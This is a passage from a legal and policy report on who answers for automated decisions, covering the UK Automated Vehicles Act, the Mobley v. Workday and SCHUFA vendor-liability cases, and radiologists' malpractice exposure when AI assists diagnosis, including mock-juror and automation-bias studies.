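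She also has to prove that she was a user-in-charge and that the period had not ended, which she could hardly do without the car's records. If her defence is that the car did not properly handle her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

### The insurer pays first

Immunity from prosecution is separate from compensation for victims, which is covered by an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, who do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as another negligent driver or the car's producer.

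The same rule may cover the person in the driving seat, even though ordinary motor insurance does not normally pay drivers for injuries in crashes they cause. If that person contributed to the accident, perhaps by failing to install a software update, a court could reduce what the insurer owes.

This spares victims the kind of lawsuit that Benavides's family had to fight against Tesla. The insurer argues about the software instead, with more money and more experience of such claims than an injured pedestrian has. But recovering money from the producer depends on product liability law. The Law Commissions recognised that this law has problems with software, but did not think it essential to solve them before self-driving cars arrived. If the insurers' claims often fail, insurers will bear the cost of bad software, and so, presumably, will the people who pay the premiums.

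Insurers will also need data that the vendor controls. The Law Commissions recommended a legal duty to disclose whatever an insurer needs to decide a claim fairly, and 63 of the 80 respondents to that question agreed. The Commissions also wanted cars to record when and where the self-driving feature was on, when it issued a transition demand and when it detected a collision.

Such a log does not help if the car fails to detect the collision. An expert group of the International Telecommunication Union warned the Commissions that if a self-driving car hit a pedestrian and nobody saw it, there would be no clear way to establish what had happened. International guidelines now in preparation would add sensor data from the time of a crash, but that too depends on the system detecting the crash. When it issued its 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport was still discussing with insurers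 and manufacturers what data they should record and how quickly they should share it.

### What the company faces

If a self-driving car runs a red light, the self-driving entity does not commit a driving offence. The Act calls the event a "traffic infraction" and leaves it to the transport secretary, who can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or make it compensate road users for loss, damage or "inconvenience or annoyance". The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and can suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone during an inquiry. A company that loses its authorisation can no longer offer the feature as self-driving, which may well worry it more than a fine. Ministers have not yet set the maximum fine, which regulations may link to turnover.

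The Law Commissions preferred regulation to prosecution because they wanted companies to find out what went wrong and apply the lesson to future cars. Independent inspectors will likewise investigate serious incidents to establish causes without assigning blame, as inspectors do for aircraft and trains. This is a reasonable way to improve software, but some bereaved families will find it inadequate, since a human who drove the same way might go to prison.

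A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide information the regulator requires. The offence carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who consent to the offence also commit it, and an individual the company has nominated to be responsible for the information can too.

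These powers would have mattered in the Tesla case, where the plaintiffs needed a forensics specialist to obtain the crash data. A British regulator could demand the data, search the company's premises under a warrant and prosecute anyone who destroyed it. But victims cannot use these powers, and officials who pass on what they obtain commit an offence unless the law authorises the disclosure.

### Can a disengaged person take over?

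The immunity rests on the claim that people cannot fairly be held responsible for driving when they were not watching the road. The transition demand is an exception, and it is fair only if people can become ready to drive in the time allowed. A literature review for the Department for Transport found that some earlier reviews considered 10 seconds adequate, but that researchers had not agreed on a takeover time.

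Some of the experts and companies the Law Commissions consulted doubted that people could ever safely take over a moving car without much more than 10 seconds' notice, because disengaged people become tired and drivers who seldom drive lose their skill. Others wanted shorter periods in emergencies. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested basing the notice period on what people are likely to be doing, such as eating, texting or watching a film. The Commissions concluded they could not name a figure, and left each company to justify its own to the regulator.

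The Commissions were firmer about what users must not be expected to do. Under the main American engineering standard, the person in some automated cars is expected to react to a burst tyre without any prompt from the system. German law requires users to respond to "obvious circumstances", and French law requires them to respond to emergency vehicles. The Commissions rejected all of these duties, pointing out that even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake when a tyre bursts. They feared that such duties would reflect what the software could not do, and that companies could use them to blame users for its failures. They designed their rule to prevent this, which is Elish's moral crumple zone. As far as driving is concerned, the user-in-charge has to respond only to a clear and timely demand.

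A substantial minority wanted to authorise only cars that could stop safely outside the live lanes if the user never responded. The Commissions replied that this would require more of the software than of a human driver on a motorway with no hard shoulder, and could delay the technology for too long. They settled for a minimum of a controlled stop in the lane with the hazard lights flashing.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the shift of responsibility at the end of the period. A company that cannot guarantee a safe stop is relying on its user to turn her attention back to the road in time, and she is the one who risks prosecution if she doesn't. She keeps her immunity if the car breaks the rules on dealing safely with a user who has not responded, but a stop in a live lane might comply with those rules. In that case she relies on the regulator's judgement, made before it authorised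 the car, that the handover was safe enough. The draft safety principles published in June 2026 do not cover handovers. The department has left those to other rules, which it has not yet written.

### Cars below the line

The driver of an assisted car is in the same position as McGee and must watch the road continuously. She has no immunity, and the insurer-pays-first rule does not apply, although her ordinary motor insurance still covers her liability to others. Anyone who blames the vendor must bring an ordinary claim against it. The Uber car in Tempe would not have counted as self-driving under the Act either, because its safety driver was there to monitor it and intervene.

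The Commissions drew their line between assisted and self-driving cars because people are bad at passive monitoring, yet drivers of assisted cars must still do it. A vendor can also leave responsibility for the driving with its customers by never applying for authorisation. The Commissions hoped that the commercial appeal of a car that lets people do other things would persuade vendors to apply. Until such cars are on sale, nobody knows whether that appeal will outweigh the burden of answering for the driving.

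The Act protects drivers of cars that don't qualify as self-driving by restricting how companies describe those cars. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" or "automated" unless the government has listed or authorised it as self-driving. They may still use a phrase like "autonomous emergency braking" for a single feature. A wider offence covers any business communication likely to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can safely and legally drive itself.

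Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that Tesla has already renamed its Full Self-Driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. A more accurate name may correct drivers' beliefs about the car, but it will not help them concentrate on the dull task of supervising it.

### What is in force

As of December 2026, the core of the Act has not yet taken effect, including authorisation, the user-in-charge's immunity and the penalties for self-driving entities. The insurance rule in the 2018 Act is in force, but there have been no vehicles for it to cover. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicles under it.

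Most of the Act's part on permits for automated taxis and buses came into force on 15 May 2026, and a week later the government invited companies to apply for a pilot scheme. In London, companies will also need the consent of the city's transport authority. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that companies were testing cars in the city but that no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe.

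The government has consulted twice on the rest. A call for evidence on authorisation, transition demands, insurance, sanctions and investigations closed in March 2026, and the department had not responded by late July. The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September. The government aims for full implementation in the second half of 2027, and *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, expects the same. Before then, ministers have to decide what data companies must share, how large the fines can be, and whether to set a minimum number of seconds for a transition demand.

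## Workday and SCHUFA: vendors treated as decision-makers

A company that wants to sell a self-driving car in Britain will have to accept responsibility for how the car drives. Vendors of scoring and ranking software usually deny such responsibility, saying that they supply a score or a tool and the customer decides what to do with it. Workday, an American company whose software processes job applications, has made this argument against a discrimination lawsuit in California. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made it when someone who had been refused a loan asked how the agency had calculated the score.

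The defence failed in the SCHUFA case, and it has not yet ended the case against Workday. That case is still at a preliminary stage, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and a background in IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's platform, and was rejected every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

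One rejection proves very little, but every employer that rejected the plaintiff used Workday. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco compared his record to that of a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at one company. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts that showed intent. It let him proceed with claims of disparate impact, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

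### Why a vendor can be an agent

American employment discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because such an agency finds workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself on sites like LinkedIn.

His other argument succeeded. The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and several federal appeals courts had held that an outside company can itself be liable if an employer delegates a traditional employer function to it. Judge Lin reasoned that choosing which applicants to reject or interview is plainly such a function, and that it makes no difference whether the outside company uses staff or software to do it. In one of the older cases, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher pensions than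 women, and the court held it liable as the employer's agent. She pointed out that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

Most software vendors would not be agents under this reasoning. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet company takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

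Judge Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Custers and colleagues would call the result a liability gap, because if the vendor cannot be liable as an agent, then apparently nobody is, even though the vendor chose the rule and knew its effect.

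### The age claim and the 2026 rulings

In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. The standard for certification was low because its only consequence was the notice. Workday could ask her to reconsider once both sides had gathered more evidence.

Workday objected that nobody could belong to a group of people "denied employment recommendations", because it doesn't make recommendations. Judge Lin pointed to the company's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday seemed to argue that a grade is not a recommendation if the employer still has to act on it. She replied that participating in a decision covers more than rejecting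 people automatically. If that view stands, a vendor can't avoid liability merely by requiring a human to approve each rejection.

The number of possible claimants is very large. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes Workday as telling the court that its tools had "rejected" 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, although other accounts say "processed". In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the group to applicants scored by HiredScore, a product line Workday had acquired the year before.

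She made three further rulings in 2026:

- In March she held that job applicants, and not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have decided the opposite.
- In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she held that Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. She also allowed a claim that the tools detect illness indirectly, for instance from periods of medical leave. She excluded a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them.
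- In July, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the March ruling.

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing considers the March ruling much less important than press coverage suggested. Bussing guesses that Workday is trying to narrow the case so it can settle before an unfavourable precedent harms its business.

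### Who holds the applicants' records

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software treated different groups of applicants. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract makes the customer the owner of that data, so the judge found that Workday did not control it. Workday could also withhold its internal bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It did have to produce official records about its own workforce.

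The plaintiffs may be able to subpoena the employers instead, but they first have to know who the employers are. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court ordered Workday to produce its customer list. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes a narrower order from July 2025, which required Workday to identify the customers that used HiredScore's AI features. The plaintiffs could learn whom to ask from either list, but they might have to ask hundreds of companies.

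Workday now relies on the lack of data in its defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November, in which the company opposed the plaintiffs' proposed nationwide classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of them. It added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. The May ruling is probably part of the reason for this lack of data. In the Tesla case the vendor held the crucial data and the plaintiffs eventually recovered it, but here, under a standard contract, the data is spread among thousands of customers.

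Workday also argues that its software may not be what is holding applicants back, because the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. However, these are the experiences of people who joined a lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them. They don't show whether older applicants in general did worse at the 112 employers than at the others, which is the comparison needed to assess the software's effect.

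Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. In *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, Fellows (2026) calls the case "far from a final merits decision" and warns employers that they remain likely targets, even though Mobley sued only the vendor.

### For and against treating the vendor as an agent

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, argues that recent changes in American law do not affect Mobley's agent theory. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to government agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The Trump administration then withdrew federal guidance on AI in hiring and told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Mobley's theory depends instead on the words "any agent" in the statute. Congress did not define "agent", and the Supreme Court gives undefined terms of this kind their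 common-law meaning.

At common law, an agent agrees to act on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. An employer can't inspect Workday's proprietary rules or supervise them as they run, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor. Chang replies that the employer needs only a right of control, even if it never uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual recommendations or cancel the contract.

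This reply is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with part of Judge Lin's reasoning. Under an earlier appeal ruling that binds her court, individual supervisors can't be sued as agents, partly because employers already control them closely. She found that ruling irrelevant to Workday partly because nobody had alleged that its customers controlled it tightly. The plaintiffs therefore need employers to have enough control to make Workday their agent, but not so much that suing it would be redundant. Both conditions can be true, but an appeals court may be less willing than Judge Lin to accept the combination.

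Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It told the court that two companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argued that since recruiters and managers choose whom to reject, a court could only decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. This is a better argument against a mass lawsuit than against the agent theory itself, because some employers may have left the screening to the software while others barely looked at its grades.

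Chang accepts that when the software only recommends, whether the vendor is an agent depends on how recruiters behave. The vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, but not if they treat its recommendation as one consideration among several. Plaintiffs could look for evidence in advertisements that promise to save recruiters time, or in statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. A company that merely publishes a model for anyone to download would not be an agent, because it has no relationship with the employer.

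Chang answers the objection that this liability would cripple the software industry by arguing that staffing agencies have faced it for decades, and that vendors and customers can reallocate the cost through indemnity clauses. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 expressly count someone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system as an agent. Chang treats the agreement between Judge Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence that the theory is sound, but it seems weaker because the regulators finalised their wording after Lin's ruling and the lawyers were arguing for their clients.

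Applicants who sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in January 2026 avoided the agent question by suing under consumer-reporting laws, including the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. They alleged that the company had compiled reports on them without their knowledge.

### SCHUFA and Article 22

European judges approached the same defence through data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

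The word "solely" appears to give companies an easy way to avoid responsibility. In the mortgage case at the start, the bank could say the loan officer made the decision because she clicked to approve it, and the vendor could say it decided nothing.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and erase allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It made the vendor's argument that its customers were the ones making the actual decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ challenged this in a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

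On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court's main reason resembled the one behind Judge Lin's hypothetical. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an adequate explanation, because the lender would have to explain a score without knowing how the agency had calculated it, and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The ruling did not ban credit scoring or find that OQ's score was wrong. It left the German court to determine whether national law authorised the practice, but expressed serious doubts about the provision in question.

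In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation from the agency of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might instead show how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

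An explanation of that kind would have helped the mortgage applicant, because if the vendor had told her that she would have passed without three unpaid debts, she could have replied that the debts belonged to someone else. An agency that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Mobley's fellow plaintiffs have no comparable right to learn how Workday's software graded them and must rely on what they can obtain through the lawsuit.

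In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. This would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not settle how much reliance on a score makes the score itself count as a decision. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit.

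### Delegation and reliance compared

The two tests overlap, but they lead to different kinds of claim:

| | Agent test in *Mobley* | Reliance test in *SCHUFA* |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the employer delegate a traditional function to the vendor? | Did the lender draw strongly on the score? |
| What else the claimant must show | A disparate impact on a protected group, caused by the software | A legal or similarly significant effect on the claimant |
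| What the claimant can obtain | A remedy for discrimination | An explanation and, in many cases, human review |
| Status | A judge has allowed the claim to proceed | A binding interpretation of EU law |

The SCHUFA test is easier for an individual to use because it doesn't require statistics about other people, but it may not reach a company like Workday. Article 22 places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA is a controller because it runs its own database and scores people for many lenders. A hiring vendor that processes applications on an employer's instructions would probably be a processor. Its ranking might well count as the decision, but the employer would be responsible for it.

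Suppose 1,000 people apply to be warehouse supervisors at a company. The software recommends 500 for interview and 500 for rejection, and a recruiter makes the final choice. She changes the result for 20 people if she overrules 2% of the recommendations, and for 400 if she overrules 40%.

At 2%, an American court would ask whether the company had in practice left the screening to the software. Evidence that the recruiter approved rejections in batches without opening the files would suggest that it had. A European court would ask whether a recommendation to reject nearly always led to a rejection, just as a poor SCHUFA score nearly always led to a refusal of credit. The answer to both questions would probably be yes.

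At 40%, a European court would probably conclude that the recruiter did not draw strongly on the software. Chang's version of the agent test suggests a similar result, since the recruiter seems to treat the recommendation as one consideration among several. Judge Lin's wording is broader, so a vendor might still be participating in the decision if its recommendation affected who got an interview.

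The rates alone can mislead, because a recruiter may agree with the software without relying on it. Perhaps 490 of the 500 people it rejected lacked a forklift licence that the job required, and she would have turned them down anyway. The company could check by asking her to assess a sample of applications before she sees the recommendations. If she still agrees with the software 98% of the time, it has had little influence on her.

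A high override rate can also hide total reliance on the software for some applicants. Suppose the recruiter opens only the 500 files the software recommended for interview and rejects 200 of those applicants. She has overruled 40% of the recommendations she reviewed. But the other 500 applicants were rejected without anyone reading their files, so the override rate for them is zero. Their claim against the vendor is as strong as it would be if the company had no recruiter.

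Neither rate shows whether the software discriminates. A recruiter who overrules 2% of its recommendations may be approving a fair ranking, and one who overrules 40% may be correcting a bias against older applicants or adding to it. Testing for discrimination would require each applicant's age, the software's recommendation and the result, which the plaintiffs in *Mobley* do not yet have.

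## Radiologists who read scans with AI

Workday and SCHUFA both argued that their customers made the decisions. US malpractice law largely accepts this argument when the customer is a hospital and a doctor signs the result. Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the hospital's AI system flags her brain scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleeding and reports the scan as clear. The treating doctor then gives a clot-dissolving drug, which makes the missed bleed much worse. The vendor's system flagged the scan correctly. The hospital chose that system and set the pace of work, but the radiologist is the obvious defendant if the patient sues.

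Radiologists have good reason to worry about malpractice claims. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of the radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The average payment in radiology between 2010 and 2025 was $344,197.

### Why the clinician answers

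Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A doctor breaches her duty if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether she met that standard, after hearing experts hired by each side.

According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), the law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute requires anyone to share responsibility for the AI's part in a decision. Hospitals may also be liable, depending on the facts. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told the journal that software companies have little legal exposure, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag".

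The standard of care does not settle whether a doctor should defer to software that is more accurate than she is. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a 2026 article on British law, argues that declining to defer is not automatically negligent, because negligence depends on what a human could reasonably understand and act on at the time, and many of these systems are opaque. It is unclear whether American jurors would agree.

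A doctrine from drug cases may also protect the vendor. In the United States, a drug manufacturer does not normally have to warn patients about a drug's risks if it adequately warns the doctor who prescribes it. Courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary" because she knows the patient and can judge what the risks mean for that person. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that the doctrine may extend to vendors whose software advises doctors through the hospital's records system. It covers only claims about failure to warn, so a patient could still argue that the software's design was defective. Where the doctrine applies, the doctor takes on the duty to pass on the warnings, and patients can sue her if she fails to do so.

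*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* objects that the doctrine fits generative AI badly because it presumes that the doctor can evaluate the product's risks. If a language model produces a fluent but invented chain of evidence, a busy doctor is less able than the developer to detect the fabrication. The objection is weaker in radiology, where the doctor can look at the flagged area on the scan, but she usually can't see why the software flagged it.

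### How regulation rewards a doctor in the loop

In 2016 Congress exempted some medical software from regulation as a device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must work from medical information like symptoms and test results. It must also make its recommendations to a health professional and enable her to review the basis for them independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

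AI that reads scans fails the first condition and remains a regulated device, but software that works alongside it may avoid regulation. The current guidance, which FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, gives the example of a program that uses a radiologist's own findings to draft a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then reviews, revises and finalises. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program, but it would if the program also analysed the image.

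The guidance is less strict than the 2022 version. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, explains that software previously had to offer more than one recommendation. It may now offer one if only one is clinically appropriate, and the agency also tolerates some risk scores.

A vendor can therefore sell doctors a program that recommends a particular antibiotic without device regulation, but a program that gave patients the same advice would count as a device. Sending the advice through a doctor may also bring the vendor within the learned intermediary doctrine. Neither advantage depends on how carefully the doctor reads the advice. The FDA considers whether the software lets the doctor review its reasoning, but does not measure how often she does. In the Workday case, by contrast, Chang's version of the agent test depends on how often recruiters overrule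 the software.

The FDA recognises the danger of automation bias and refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions because, it says, people under time pressure rely more on automated suggestions. Cooley complains that the only evidence the FDA cites is a 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. This is weak evidence, but more recent experiments suggest the agency is too optimistic about decisions that aren't urgent. Automation bias is strong in breast screening, where nobody needs an answer within minutes.

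### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University, Sheppard and several colleagues published an experiment in the journal NEJM AI on how AI affects jurors' opinion of a radiologist who misses something. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a missed cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the story and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. These are the percentages who sided with the patient:

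| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The two disclosed error rates measured different things. When the AI had missed the abnormality, participants learned that 1% of the scans it marks as normal are abnormal. When the AI had found the abnormality, they learned that half of the scans it flags are false alarms.

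The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with the version without AI, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer if the AI had found the abnormality. If the AI had missed it too, the differences were small enough to be chance, so the radiologist got little or no benefit.

Telling jurors the error rates helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed story. In the cancer story, the drops were only 7.1 and 5.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The case for disclosure therefore depends mainly on the brain bleed story.

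Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think AI is "magic", and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that AI makes mistakes. This may well explain the effect of the 50% figure, but it explains the effect of the 1% figure less well, because that figure makes the AI sound very reliable. Jurors may have concluded that if such a good system also missed the bleed, the bleed must have been very hard to see.

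More than half of the participants sided with the patient even when the story involved no AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's explanation that once an abnormality has been pointed out and jurors can see it for themselves, they are hard to persuade to excuse a specialist who missed it. An AI flag makes the radiologist's position worse because it is evidence, recorded before the injury, that the abnormality was detectable.

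### Reading the scan once or twice

In a 2026 experiment published in Nature Health, the same researchers tested whether the radiologist's way of working makes a difference. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* summarises the experiment, which used the stroke case from the start of this section. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

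In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of the 142 people who read this version (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other version, she read the scan both before and after seeing the result, and 74 of 140 people (52.9%) sided with the patient. The second figure is close to that for a radiologist who had no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

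This result is slightly odd, because the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. Participants may have treated the first reading as proof that she had used her own judgement, but the experiment did not investigate their reasons. It also can't separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of reading before the AI, and a hospital would want to know which matters before paying for the extra time. The experiment also didn't test whether a second reading protects the radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

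### Agreement with the AI as a defence

In an earlier experiment on treatment, mock jurors also showed a preference for doctors who follow AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested legal scholars' prediction that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unusual AI advice. They gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was non-standard, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference.

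Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany. The doctor in their story was choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The Americans rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7, with these average results:

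| | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreement with the AI added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whatever the AI had recommended. Agreeing with the AI therefore mattered at least as much to these participants as following normal medical practice.

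A group of 248 German physicians showed a similar preference, so it may not stem from laypeople's exaggerated respect for computers. The physicians rated accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. Their opinion matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. However, these physicians all worked at academic hospitals and may have lacked the experience in legal cases that such experts usually have.

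Other people in the hospital can also be blamed. For *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 study, 780 participants considered a case in which an AI triage system misclassified a patient, who died. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. Their ratings of each human were similar whether the nurse had to approve the system's decisions or only watched and could intervene, so Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch did not seem to matter to them.

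In the study's second experiment, participants held the IT staff and the board modestly more responsible when the system failed the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. They did not hold the nurse any less responsible. A jury that reasoned this way would have trouble reaching the kind of verdict the Tesla jurors gave, because fault percentages must add up to 100 and raising the hospital's share would mean lowering someone else's.

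### What the experiments leave out

A difference of 20 percentage points between two groups in these studies might shrink or grow in a jury room. The participants read a short case description on a screen and answered alone, whereas real jurors listen to rival experts for days, argue with each other, and must also decide whether the mistake caused the injury.

Real verdicts can't yet settle the matter. Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that most malpractice cases settle out of the public record, and that the rest take years. The shortage isn't necessarily reassuring. In his study of Cook County, Illinois, Berlin found that the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four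 after MRI.

Experiments on mock jurors may be useful even if few cases reach a jury, because a hospital deciding whether to settle has to guess what jurors would think.

### What doctors do when the AI is wrong

If jurors punish doctors for disagreeing with a correct AI, doctors have a reason to agree with it. This would matter less if doctors could reliably tell when the AI was wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

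When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The radiologists were looking at the mammograms themselves, whereas the loan officer in the mortgage case could say that she had not seen the underlying data.

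In a smaller study from July 2026, ten readers examined mammograms unaided, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less intently when using the AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly dismissed 39% of those cases with the AI, compared with 21% without it.

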